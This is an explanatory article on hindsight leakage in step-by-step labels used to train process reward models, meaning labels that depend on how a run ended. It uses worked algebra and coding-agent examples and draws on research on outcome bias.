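# Hindsight leakage in step-level supervision of reasoning and agent trajectories

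## How reasoning and agent runs are labelled step by step

Developers train and test language models using feedback on the individual steps of long solutions and long series of actions. Whoever gives this feedback usually looks at the attempt after it is over. Hindsight leakage is a fault in this feedback. It occurs when a judgement about one step depends on how the attempt ended, or on the correct answer, in a way that the purpose of the judgement does not justify.

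### Trajectories, steps and outcomes

A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt at a task, including the problem and every step that follows. In mathematical reasoning, a step is usually one line of a written solution. An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line, and each of its steps is an action and the resulting observation, such as a command and its output. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, a study of coding agents, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) write the record after t steps as hₜ = (x, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ), where x is the problem, each a is an action and each o is an observation.

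The record up to and including step t is the *prefix*, and the rest is the *suffix*. The *outcome* is whether the trajectory succeeded, for example by reaching a correct final answer or producing a program that passes its tests. The *policy* is the model that produces the steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) treat it as a function that takes the problem and the steps so far and returns the next step.

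Trajectories can be very long. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of how training distributes credit over steps, Zhang (2026) puts the length of a solution at about 500 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) for a grade-school word problem and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for a hard competition problem. Agents take from 10 to more than 100 turns. In one setup on SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task.

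### Outcome supervision and process supervision

Feedback on the outcome is the easiest to produce, because a program can compare a final answer with the reference or run a test suite. *Outcome supervision* gives a model only this result. *Process supervision* gives it a judgement on each step, called a *step label*. In *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also describe feedback on a single change in an agent's environment and on the episode as a whole.

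A single result at the end carries little information about a long run. Common training methods apply that result equally to every step, so, as Zhang points out, one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Yao and colleagues describe two failed coding runs that both score zero, although one agent reproduced the bug and found the responsible module while the other browsed unrelated files. A run can also reach a correct answer despite wrong steps. When Uesato and colleagues trained a model on final answers alone, human raters found at least one wrong step in about 20% of the solutions with correct answers. The figure is 8% if both raters had to find an error and 32% if one was enough.

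Either kind of feedback can train a separate scoring model. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) learns to predict only whether the trajectory ends in success, while a *process reward model* (PRM) learns to score each step. A short algebra problem shows the difference. A notebook costs 3 dollars more than a pen, and two notebooks and three pens together cost 31 dollars. How much does a pen cost? The correct answer is 5 dollars. A policy writes the following solution and makes a mistake at step 3, where it fails to double the 3 inside the bracket.

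| Step | Solution text | Outcome label | Process label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let a pen cost p dollars. A notebook then costs p + 3. | incorrect | correct |
| 2 | So 2(p + 3) + 3p = 31. | incorrect | correct |
| 3 | Expanding, 2p + 3 + 3p = 31. | incorrect | incorrect |
| 4 | So 5p = 28. | incorrect | incorrect |
| 5 | So p = 5.6. | incorrect | incorrect |

The labels follow the scheme of Uesato and colleagues. For the ORM, every step receives the result of the whole solution. For the PRM, each label records whether all the steps so far are correct, so it turns negative at step 3 and stays negative. Steps 4 and 5 follow from the line before them, but they inherit the error from step 3. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) uses labels only up to the first incorrect step, so steps 4 and 5 would have none.

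The label "incorrect" is plainly wrong as a judgment of the equation at step 2. But some solutions that begin with these two steps reach the correct answer and others don't, so an ORM trained on the outcome labels of many such solutions learns to estimate the chance of reaching the correct answer from that point.

How much the choice between outcome and process labels matters depends on the task. Uesato and colleagues found little difference on grade-school problems. When a reward model picked the best of 96 sampled solutions, the final answer was wrong in 14.8% of cases with an ORM and 14.1% with a PRM. Their ORM's predictions even agreed more closely with the process labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on, though the researchers thought this might be peculiar to the dataset. Lightman and colleagues used harder mathematics and a stronger model, and found a wider gap. On recent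 science and mathematics exam questions, their PRM selected a correct solution 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the ORM. Because the two models had different training sets, the researchers also ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, where process labels again gave better results.

### A coding run with a detour

A step in an agent run can be harmless, even sensible, and still contribute nothing, a difficulty that mostly does not arise in algebra. Suppose a user reports that exported tables are missing their last row, and an agent handles the report in five steps.

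| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the code for "export" | Two files match: export_options.py and csv_writer.py |
| 2 | Open export_options.py | Column names and date formats, nothing about rows |
| 3 | Open csv_writer.py | A loop that stops one row too early |
| 4 | Correct the end of the loop | File saved |
| 5 | Run the tests and submit | All tests pass |

The outcome is success, so an outcome label would mark all five steps as successful, including step 2. Real runs contain the same kind of detour. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) includes a 36-step run in which an agent repairs a Python testing library. Near the end, the agent reads a file, finds that the file serves another purpose, and moves on. The repair passes its tests.

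### What step labels are for

PRMs began as a way to choose among finished solutions. In a procedure called best-of-N, the policy samples N solutions to a problem and the PRM picks the one it scores highest. Lightman and colleagues score a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. Four steps at 0.95 and one at 0.2 give about 0.16, so one doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score. With this rule, their PRM picked correct solutions to 78.2% of the problems in a test set drawn from MATH, a collection of competition problems.

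Scores can also guide a run while it is in progress. In a guided search, the policy extends several prefixes, and the scores determine which ones get more computation. Yao and colleagues had a judge model rate unfinished coding runs against a list of criteria and continued only the promising ones. With this method, one model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, was 67.6%, compared with 63.4% using the best competing scorer. In *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use scores to find the weakest step, then keep everything before it and have the model rewrite the rest.

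In reinforcement learning, step scores become part of the reward, so the policy gets feedback even where success is rare. Training then makes highly scored steps more likely. Deciding how much each step should gain or lose is usually called credit assignment. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) adds a judgement of each step to the credit that an agent's actions get from the outcome. Yao and colleagues trained a policy on unfinished runs alone, using criteria that a stronger model had drawn from earlier runs with known results. It solved 51.6% of held-out tasks, compared with 49.7% for a policy trained on complete runs and their test results. An error in a step label does more damage in reinforcement learning than in best-of-N, because the policy changes in response to it.

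Developers also want to know where a failed run went wrong. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) define the decisive error as the earliest step that introduced the mistake that caused the failure. This step is hard to find because its consequences tend to be more noticeable than the mistake itself. In one of their examples, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and spends the following steps trying and failing to recover. Their method therefore passes evidence of trouble back to the earlier steps that later ones depend on. On a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs, it identified the correct step in 48% of the automatically built cases and 34% of the hand-built ones, more than any of the methods they compared it with.

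### What the scorer reads and what the labeller knows

A PRM usually scores step t from the prefix alone. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, give the standard form as

rₜ = σ(f(x, s₁, …, sₜ)),

where x is the problem, s₁ to sₜ are the steps so far, f is the trained network, and σ squeezes its output into a score between 0 and 1. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, show how this works inside a language model. They place a marker after each step and read the score off at the marker. Because such a model processes text from left to right, the score cannot depend on anything further on, even when the whole solution is already there. The restriction suits the use: during a search the suffix does not yet exist.

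Training adjusts f so that rₜ approaches the label yₜ, commonly by minimising

−yₜ log rₜ − (1 − yₜ) log(1 − rₜ).

This formula does not restrict where yₜ comes from. Uesato and colleagues showed their annotators the problem, the reference solution and the model's entire solution, and asked for the first step with a major mistake. The PRM then had to reproduce those judgements from prefixes. The same mismatch exists for agents. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue that estimates that depend only on the prefix measure a different quantity from the verdicts of judges that read the full record, including later actions and the outcome.

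One exception among scorers is BiPRM, which Zheng and colleagues mention. It adds a right-to-left reading so that later steps help assess earlier ones. This is possible when choosing among finished solutions, because the scorer and the labeller can both have the complete text.

Most step labels come from one of four sources:

- Human annotators read a trajectory and mark its steps, as they did for the 800,000 labels that Lightman and colleagues released as PRM800K.
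- Judge models, which are language models with instructions to assess each step, do similar work with the correct answer in hand, as in *CriticSearch* (2025), or without it, as in *ScalePRM* (2025).
- Sampled continuations, or *rollouts*, replace judgement with counting: the policy starts again from the prefix N times, and if K of the attempts succeed, the label is K/N.
- Teachers that see the answer supply a target for every token, as in the self-distillation method that Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, examine, where a frozen copy of the model reads the reference solution and assesses an attempt by a student that never gets to read it.

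Deng and colleagues add automated checking and signals from inside the model to the list. They derive their own labels from how a large model routes its computation while it writes a step.

### Step 2, then and afterwards

When the policy wrote step 2 of the algebra solution, it had the problem and its own definition of p. A labeller can judge from these alone whether 2(p + 3) + 3p = 31 is the right equation. The slip in the expansion and the answer 5.6 appear only in later steps, and only the reference solution shows that the answer should have been 5. This later information doesn't change whether the equation is right. It does bear on how often this policy solves the problem from step 2, since one failed attempt is weak evidence that it sometimes fails.

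The coding agent, by contrast, had only a bug report and two file names when it chose step 2. An options file might well have contained a limit on the number of rows. The file's contents came back as the observation, so they belong to the prefix through step 2, but the agent had to choose that step without them. At step 3 it learned where the fault was, and at step 5 it learned that the repair worked.

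The label for this step depends on which of these facts the labeller uses. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a set of 8,509 human labels on the steps of tool-using agents, a step gets +1 if it clearly advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. A labeller who has read the whole run would probably give step 2 a 0. A labeller who has only the bug report and the two file names could easily defend a +1, because opening one of two candidate files is a good way to narrow the search. A labeller who has the finished repair, and knows that it changes only csv_writer.py, may see no reason to open the other file and give the step −1.

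## What counts as hindsight leakage

Whether any of these labels for step 2 is contaminated depends on what the developer wants it to measure. If the label is meant to judge whether opening the options file was a sensible choice, the −1 is a mistake, because the labeller relied on a repair that the agent had not yet written. The labeller was right to use that repair if the label is meant to identify actions that a shorter run could have left out.

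### Three things a label can measure

A label's *target* is the property it should measure. Step labels have three common targets, and later information bears on each differently.

A step's *validity* is whether it is true or follows from what came before it, regardless of what happens later. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which presents a way to train PRMs from outcomes alone, calls a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding context. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) look only for the first error in a solution because they consider the correctness of the steps after it ambiguous.

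*Value* is the probability that a given policy, continuing from this prefix, reaches a successful outcome. Li and colleagues write it as qₜ = Pr(final answer is correct | x, s₁, …, sₜ). It depends on both the policy and the step, since a strong policy may recover from a mistake that ruins a weak policy's solution.

*Reasonableness at the time* is whether a step was a good choice given only what was known when it was taken. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how to test decision-making, argues against scoring choices by their results, because results also depend on uncertain events the decision maker does not control.

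In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) separates the quality of a decision from the quality of its result. The experiment used 256 invented tasks, each with two tools that did the same job. According to a log, one tool had worked in 80% to 93% of past runs and the other in 50% to 70%. In a scripted run, an agent picked one of the tools, and Nakayashiki assigned a success or a failure regardless of the choice. A language model then wrote a lesson from the run, and a fresh session of the same model, which could read the log, chose a tool for the next run. After the better tool failed by chance, sessions given the lesson chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for sessions given an irrelevant note instead.

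Some of those choices are defensible, because a recent failure could be a sign of a lasting fault where the log did not rule one out. The effect was 18 percentage points in those cases and 4 where the log stated that failures were independent. That possibility is a reason to choose differently next time, but it doesn't make the earlier choice unreasonable. Nakayashiki also told the writing model to judge whether the decision was sound "given only what was known before the outcome", and the rate of worse choices fell to 7.5%.

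The two examples from the previous section show how the targets differ.

| Target | Step 2 of the algebra solution | Step 2 of the coding run | What the end of the run adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Valid: the equation matches the problem | Hardly applies: opening a file is neither true nor false | At most a hint that some step is wrong |
| Value | How often this policy solves the problem from here | How often this agent succeeds after reading the options file | One sample of the success rate |
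| Reasonableness at the time | Good | Good: one of two candidate files | Nothing |

Researchers often call validity and value by the same name. Gadetsky and colleagues note that some papers define a PRM as an estimate of eventual success, whereas theirs judges whether steps are correct. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) divides automatic labelling methods into those that infer a step's correctness from the outcomes of solutions and those that have a language model judge the step directly. Users of both kinds call the result "step correctness", but methods that count successful outcomes measure value.

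### The definition

Take a prefix h, and let T be the true value of the target for it. Let z stand for whatever a labeller might know beyond the prefix, such as the suffix, the outcome or the reference answer. The label L depends on hindsight if it still varies with z once h and T are fixed:

P(L | h, T, z) ≠ P(L | h, T).

Suppose two algebra solutions share their first two steps, and only one goes wrong afterwards. Step 2 is equally valid in both. If labellers mark it correct more often in the successful solution, the endings have influenced their labels.

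A label has *hindsight leakage* when it depends on later information and its target does not justify that dependence. The dependence can be justified when the target is value. A label that records whether one fresh continuation succeeded depends entirely on the outcome, but the average of such labels over many continuations is the success rate that the developer wants to know. If the target is whether the step was reasonable at the time, it excludes later information by definition. For an agent, it also excludes the observation that the step produced, such as the contents of the options file.

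A labeller who reads the whole run leaks nothing if they give a step the same label they gave it before seeing the rest. Leakage can still occur when the outcome is hidden, because the labeller can often guess it from the steps that follow.

### Noise and bias

A label's dependence on later events is *noise* if it averages out, so that the expected label for a prefix, E[L | h], equals T. It is *bias* if it shifts the expected label away from T.

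Li and colleagues train on the results of 16 rollouts from each prefix. If the policy's true success rate from a prefix is 50%, the observed rate will typically be off by about 12 percentage points by chance. More rollouts reduce this error, as does training on many similar prefixes. Li and colleagues also have their PRM predict how certain its estimate is. None of these methods removes a bias in the labels, because more labels of the same kind have the same bias.

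The same labels can be noise for one target and bias for another. *FreePRM* (2025) describes training a PRM on step labels copied from the outcome, like the outcome labels in the algebra table, and treats the resulting errors as label noise. That is accurate if the target is value, because each copied outcome is an unbiased sample of the success rate. If the target is validity, the labels are biased. When the policy succeeds in only 20% of the runs that contain a correct step, that step gets the label "incorrect" in the other 80%, and collecting more runs does not change that.

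When validity labels are yes-or-no, errors from leaked information cannot cancel out in the average. A valid step has T = 1, and no label can be higher than 1, so if even a few labellers mark the step down because the run failed, the average falls below 1 and lenient labellers cannot bring it back up. Likewise, an invalid step has T = 0, and labellers who mark it up because the run succeeded raise the average above 0. A rule that checks only whether the average is above one half may still give the right verdict, but every shift in the average affects a method that multiplies scores or uses them as rewards.

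Hindsight errors in graded labels can cancel out on average, but only by luck. Suppose the fair score for a choice is 0.5, and a judge gives 0.7 after a success and 0.3 after a failure. If half the runs succeed, the average is 0.5 and hindsight adds only noise. If a fifth succeed, the average is 0.38, so the same scoring now biases the labels against choices made on hard tasks.

### What a model learns from such labels

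A PRM that scores step t from the prefix alone cannot look at the suffix, which might seem to protect it from leaked labels. It does not. Consider all the training examples that share a prefix h, and suppose the model gives them the score a. The average squared error is

E[(L − a)² | h] = Var(L | h) + (E[L | h] − a)².

The model has no influence on the variance term, and the other term is smallest when a = E[L | h]. The more usual loss from the previous section leads to the same place. Writing m for E[L | h], its average is −m log a − (1 − m) log(1 − a). The derivative, −m/a + (1 − m)/(1 − a), is zero at a = m. With enough data and a flexible enough network, training therefore moves the score towards the expected label for the prefix, whatever produced the labels. That expectation is itself an average over endings:

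E[L | h] = Σ P(z | h) · E[L | h, z], summed over z.

The model cannot see the future, but it learns to predict the verdict of a judge who could.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a judge always accepts a valid step when the run succeeded but rejects it in 30% of the runs that failed. If V is the value of the prefix, the expected label for the valid step is V + 0.7(1 − V), or 0.7 + 0.3V. Consider two valid ways to begin the same problem. The policy succeeds 90% of the time from the first and 10% of the time from the second, so the PRM learns scores of 0.97 and 0.73. Multiplying the scores over five such steps, as Lightman and colleagues do, gives 0.86 and 0.21, although every step in both solutions is valid. The PRM has become partly a value model. That could help it pick solutions that end well, but the developer can no longer treat its scores as measures of step validity alone.

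The weights P(z | h) come from the policy that generated the training data. A different policy completes the same prefix differently, so with leaked labels, a step's learned score depends partly on which policy's solutions the labellers read. A clean validity label does not depend on which policy completes the prefix.

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, uses this property of averages deliberately. Ordinary reward models for chatbots learn to score only complete responses, and their scores halfway through a response are close to meaningless. Nikulkov adds a training term that pulls each intermediate score towards the final one, and proves that the optimal intermediate score under this term is the expected final score given the text so far. Shown only the first halves of two responses, the largest model identified the better response 88.9% of the time, up from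 60.1% under ordinary training. The learned scores only approximate the true expectation, and the approximation improves as the prefix gets longer.

Nikulkov warns that such a score captures the expected result, "not intrinsic prefix quality". In one example, a list of Fibonacci numbers has a 10 where the 8 should be. The score falls sharply at the 10 and partly recovers as the following numbers turn out right. The partial recovery makes sense for a prediction of how a reader will rate the whole list, but a validity label for the prefix would stay negative from the 10 onwards.

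A model that reads the whole trajectory learns E[L | h, z] instead. It sees which ending occurred, so it doesn't have to average over endings. With the invented judge above, it would score the same valid step at 1 in a successful run and 0.7 in a failed one. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model of this type, which reads a problem and a complete solution, reasons about them in writing, marks each step as valid or not given the steps before it, and then predicts whether the solution is correct. Only the final prediction earns a reward in training. The model is instructed to judge validity, but nothing in the design keeps the suffix from influencing the mark on an early step.

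In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the question affects a judge's scores when the judge can see everything. They had a model score every action in 462 recorded runs from ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent types commands. When the question was whether the task would succeed after the action, actions that completed a subgoal averaged 0.63 and actions that changed nothing averaged 0.58. When the question was whether the action had helped, the averages were 0.66 and 0.30.

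The formula predicts the flat scores. The best answer to "will this succeed?" is the value V for a model that sees only the prefix, but for a model that sees how the run ended, it is the outcome, which is the same at every step. The judge may use the whole record to decide whether an action helped, because that question is about the completed run, but the answer does not measure value or whether the action was reasonable at the time.

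In a smaller comparison, Liu and colleagues had the same model judge whether single actions from successful runs had helped, first from the prefix and then from the full run with the outcome label hidden. The average score rose from 0.41 to 0.59. It may have risen because the model could now see what the action achieved, or because it could see that the run went well. The scores alone do not distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers raised the same doubt before turning to the larger test.

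### Five hard cases

Even a perfect labeller would give some steps different labels under different targets. Labels for these steps are the hardest to interpret when the target is not stated.

| Case | Validity | Value | Reasonableness at the time | The leaked label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lucky guess | Does not follow | High | Usually poor | Correct, because the answer matches |
| A sound step into a dead end | Valid | Low | Good | Incorrect, because the run failed |
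| The first of two errors that cancel | Invalid | Usually low | Poor | Correct, because the answer came out right |
| A sensible tool call that finds nothing | Hardly applies | About as before | Good | Useless or harmful, because the repair was elsewhere |
| An error that a later step repairs | Invalid | Depends on how often the policy repairs it | Poor | Correct, because the run recovered |

Suppose the algebra policy had guessed "p is probably 5" straight after step 1. The statement is true, but it does not follow from what precedes it, so *The Weakest Link Tells It All* would count it as an error. A developer who cares only about truth would accept it. Under the stricter standard, a labeller who accepts the guess because it matches the reference answer has let that answer influence the label. The step's value is high under either standard, because a policy that has written down the right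 number will usually submit it.

A step can be valid and still lead to a dead end, as when a policy correctly rearranges an equation into a form it cannot solve. The policy nearly always fails from there, so a validity label and a value label should disagree. The equivalent for an agent is choosing the better tool in Nakayashiki's experiment on the day that tool fails.

Two errors can cancel and leave a correct final answer. Step 3 of the algebra solution read 2p + 3 + 3p = 31, where the 3 should have been a 6. If the policy had continued with 5p = 25, it would have made a second error, because 31 − 3 is 28, and reached the correct answer of 5. The line 5p = 25 is true and follows from step 2, but not from step 3. Labels that stop at the first error don't have to cover this line, but they still depend on the labeller catching step 3, which is less likely if a correct final answer leaves the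 labeller no reason to look for errors. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tests whether judge models detect faults of this sort in agent runs, where the final reply is the same with or without the fault. It plants the faults, so the correct labels are known in advance and any fault flagged in a clean run is a false alarm.

Step 2 of the coding run is the standard example of a sensible tool call that finds nothing. The step leaves the agent's chance of success about the same, or slightly better, since only one candidate file remains. A judge answering Liu and colleagues' question, whether the action helped, would reasonably give the step a low score. But if the developer uses that score to train the agent to choose well, the agent learns to avoid a search that was sensible when it began.

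*An error repaired later.* In some rollouts from a wrong step, the policy corrects the mistake and succeeds. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats the resulting high scores as false positives. Its method uses a language model to check each successful rollout for a later step that explicitly revises the one in question, and counts any rollout with such a step as a failure. Using the suffix this way corrects a validity label but would bias a value label, because the policy can recover from that point.

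### When the problem already fixes the answer

"Hindsight" implies knowledge of the future, so the word does not quite fit mathematics, where the problem determines the answer from the start. The two facts about pens and notebooks allow only one price, whatever the policy writes. This is also a difficulty for the definition above, because fixing the prefix fixes the problem and its answer, and a label cannot vary with an answer that stays the same.

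One way to test for leakage is to give the same labeller the same prefix with and without the reference answer, and compare the labels. If they differ, the answer has influenced the label, even though a good enough mathematician could have derived it from the problem. The leak comes from the labeller's access to the answer rather than from when the answer became available.

*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) varies access in this way for models that tutor another model. Some tutors got no reference material, some got only the final answer, and some got a full solution. A separate judge model checked whether their replies gave the answer away. Tutors without reference material gave it away least. The leak here is in a tutor's words rather than a step label, but the same design would work for labellers. The problem is the same in every condition, and no time passes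 between conditions.

There is a serious argument that none of this can harm a validity label:

1. The problem and the steps so far settle whether a step is valid.
2. Nothing that happens afterwards can change whether it is valid.
3. A validity label states whether the step is valid.
4. Therefore, a validity label cannot depend on what happens afterwards, and a labeller who reads the ending risks nothing.

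For mathematical steps, premises 1 and 2 are correct. Premise 3 describes a perfect label, but an actual label records the conclusion of a person or model that can make mistakes. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that every step of a model's solution may be readable even when it takes an expert or a formal proof to establish its correctness. A labeller who cannot tell from the step itself whether it is correct will look for other evidence, most obviously the ending. Outcomes are known to sway people who judge others' decisions. If a program checks each step as a formal proof, premise 3 holds and the argument succeeds.

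A labeller who sees the ending may well make fewer mistakes, but the labels can still leak. The answer 5.6 proves that the algebra solution contains an error, and a labeller who knows this will search harder and probably find it in step 3. Suppose a labeller who sees only the prefix catches half of all invalid steps, while one who also sees the ending catches 90% of them in failed runs and half in successful runs. The second labeller is never worse and is often better. But if the run succeeds with probability V, the expected label for an invalid step is now 0.1(1 − V) + 0.5V, or 0.1 + 0.4V. A PRM trained on these labels will give an invalid step a higher score the more often the policy succeeds despite it. With the less accurate labels, the score would be 0.5 for all invalid steps. A single figure for label accuracy doesn't measure this dependence on the outcome, which a developer has to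 weigh against the gain in accuracy.

### Leakage in data mining and other neighbouring problems

Data miners defined leakage in general terms long before anyone trained PRMs. Kaufman and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*, define it as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". What is legitimate depends on what the model is for, so they begin by stating the modelling goal. The most familiar requirement is that a prediction may not use anything from after the moment it is made. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), on predicting outcomes from the activity logs of learning software, gives a strict form of this rule. The inputs at time t must be a function only of the records up to t, and the analyst has to remove later records before computing any totals or averages, which might otherwise include later information.

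A textbook case of leakage is a model that predicts high blood pressure using blood-pressure drugs as an input. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, cites a prominent paper on predicting hypertension that used illegitimate inputs.

Hindsight leakage passes the time-machine test because all of an ordinary PRM's inputs are available in use. The illegitimate information is in the labels. A model with leaked inputs does very well in testing but badly in use, when those inputs are no longer available. A PRM with leaked labels may do equally well in both, despite consistently measuring the wrong thing, if the test labels came from the same labellers with the same knowledge of the endings. Hindsight leakage more closely resembles an error in medical statistics in which researchers sort patients by something that happens to them later.

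*Train-test contamination* occurs when information about the test examples reaches the model in training. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) distinguish eight types of leakage and found reports of leakage and similar pitfalls covering 329 papers in 17 fields. According to *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), their running list has since grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. Contamination can occur even when the step labels are perfect. It is a separate problem from leakage in step labels, which does not require the training and test problems to have anything in common.

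*A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (2026) uses "hindsight leakage" in another sense, for search systems that remember earlier queries. If a researcher tests such a system on an old query while its memory already contains later ones, the results look better than they should. In one set of tests, ten later queries raised recall, the share of relevant items found, by 0.65 to 1.36 percentage points. The later information enters through the system's inputs, as in the classic cases.

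Ordinary forecasting properly uses labels from the future. A model that predicts an election learns from the result because the result is the target. The risk, again, is leakage through the inputs. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a filter that checks every search result and web page before a forecasting agent can read it and removes anything dated after the cutoff. The model that filters search results receives the true answer so that it can recognise material that reveals it. This use of privileged information is legitimate because the answer only helps decide what the agent may not see. Value labels are forecasting labels in the same sense, with the end of the run as the event.

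An explanation written after the fact is also legitimate, as long as it is used only as an explanation. Someone looking for the decisive error in a failed run, as Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues do, has to start from the failure. The finding that a click at step 12 ruined the run is a causal claim, and the later steps are evidence for it. The click may still have been a reasonable choice given the page the agent saw. If a developer turns the finding into a negative label for step 12 and trains a prefix-only scorer on it, the label is now used to judge the click from the prefix alone, and the later steps may not be legitimate evidence for that judgment.

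## Labels from people and models who have seen the ending

Whoever labels a finished run judges its early steps while knowing how it ended. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how well people make such judgments, usually by showing different groups the same situation with different outcomes.

### Outcome bias in people

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave participants a short account of an obscure historical event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and four possible endings. One group read only this material. Each of the other groups also read that one of the four endings had happened, whether or not it had. Participants who read that the British had won put the probability of that result at more than a half, while those who were given no ending put it at about a third. Knowing the ending also changed which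 facts participants considered relevant. When Fischhoff asked new participants to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, they overestimated how much they would have foreseen.

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) examined how outcomes affect people's judgements of decisions. In five studies, undergraduates read about medical decisions and gambles, including how they turned out, and rated the quality of the thinking, the competence of the decision maker, or their own willingness to let that person decide for them. The participants understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had had, so they did not need to infer any of it from the outcome. They still gave higher ratings after good outcomes. In the gambles, ratings also rose when the option the decision maker had rejected would have turned out badly. A labeller who gives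 step 2 of the coding run a −1 because the fault turned out to be in the other file is making the same kind of judgement.

Two *Outcome bias* questions from a later survey show how to write such a story so that the bias is hard to excuse. In the first, a physician operates on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. He survives. In the second, the operation would raise his life expectancy to 75 and only 2% of patients die from it, but he dies. The decision that ended badly had the better odds and the larger benefit, so a person who rates it lower is relying on the ending.

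Baron and Hershey's first experiment had only 20 participants, each of whom rated both versions of a case. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 people who each rated one version. Average ratings for the good and bad endings differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. Because the two designs measure spread differently, the larger figures don't mean people have become more biased. The effect appeared even among participants who said outcomes should not count in judging a decision, so a developer can't assume that labellers who think they should ignore the ending will do so.

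Experts also judge decisions by their outcomes. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases that had harmed a patient. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and each anaesthetist rated only one version. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the more severe injury lowered the ratings significantly. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28.

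These experiments are about choices under uncertainty, which a reviewer cannot prove right. An agent's choice between two files is much like this, but a competent labeller can check a line of algebra and so has less need to know the outcome. The psychological evidence therefore applies most directly to labels of whether a step was reasonable when it was taken. It applies to labels of whether a step is valid mainly when the labeller finds the step hard to check.

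### What annotators of mathematical solutions knew

Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators the reference solution and the model's complete solution. Under their definition, a step was a major mistake if it contained incorrect information, or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right solution. The first condition concerns validity. The second depends on what can follow the step, so it is closer to value, but it concerns whether a correct solution is still possible rather than how often a particular policy reaches one. An annotator with a single reference solution could easily mistake a departure from it for a step that has to be undone.

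In an early version of the task, the researchers also asked annotators to correct the mistaken step. Some corrections stayed too close to the reference solution, even when the model's earlier steps followed a different valid approach. This observation is informal and concerns rewritten steps, but it suggests that the reference solution influenced what annotators expected a good step to look like, which would matter for their labels too.

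After quality checks, Uesato and colleagues had labels for 9,856 steps in 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. Annotators who labelled the same training solutions agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.915. Both figures somewhat overstate agreement, because the researchers had used the same solutions to remove the annotators who agreed least with the others.

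Agreement was much weaker when annotators judged whether solutions with correct answers contained any error. They agreed 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34, which implies that they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance, since most of these solutions were sound. Uesato and colleagues suggest that wrong answers often come from fairly clear-cut mistakes, whereas errors that don't change the answer are subtler. Seeing a wrong answer may also have helped annotators directly, because they then knew there was a mistake to find. When the answer was right, they had to decide for themselves whether to keep looking. The comparison can't separate these explanations, particularly because annotators had to locate a step in one task and judge a whole solution as containing an error or not in the other.

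Lightman and colleagues showed their labellers the correct final answer but not the reference solution. They withheld the solution to avoid biasing labellers towards one particular path, and provided the answer because it sometimes helped labellers resolve their own misunderstandings. Each record in the released dataset, OpenAI's *PRM800K*, contains both, so anyone working from the data could easily assume that the labellers saw the reference solution too.

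In the algebra example, a labeller who knows only that a pen costs 5 dollars can substitute p = 5 into every line. Step 2 gives 2 × 8 + 15 = 31, which is right. Step 3 gives 10 + 3 + 15 = 28 where it should give 31, so the labeller can find the error without doing any algebra. But the lucky guess that p is 5 passes the same test, and so does the line 5p = 25, whose error cancels the one in step 3. Substitution tests whether a line agrees with the answer. For most lines this gives the same label as checking validity, but it fails when a solution reaches the right answer by luck.

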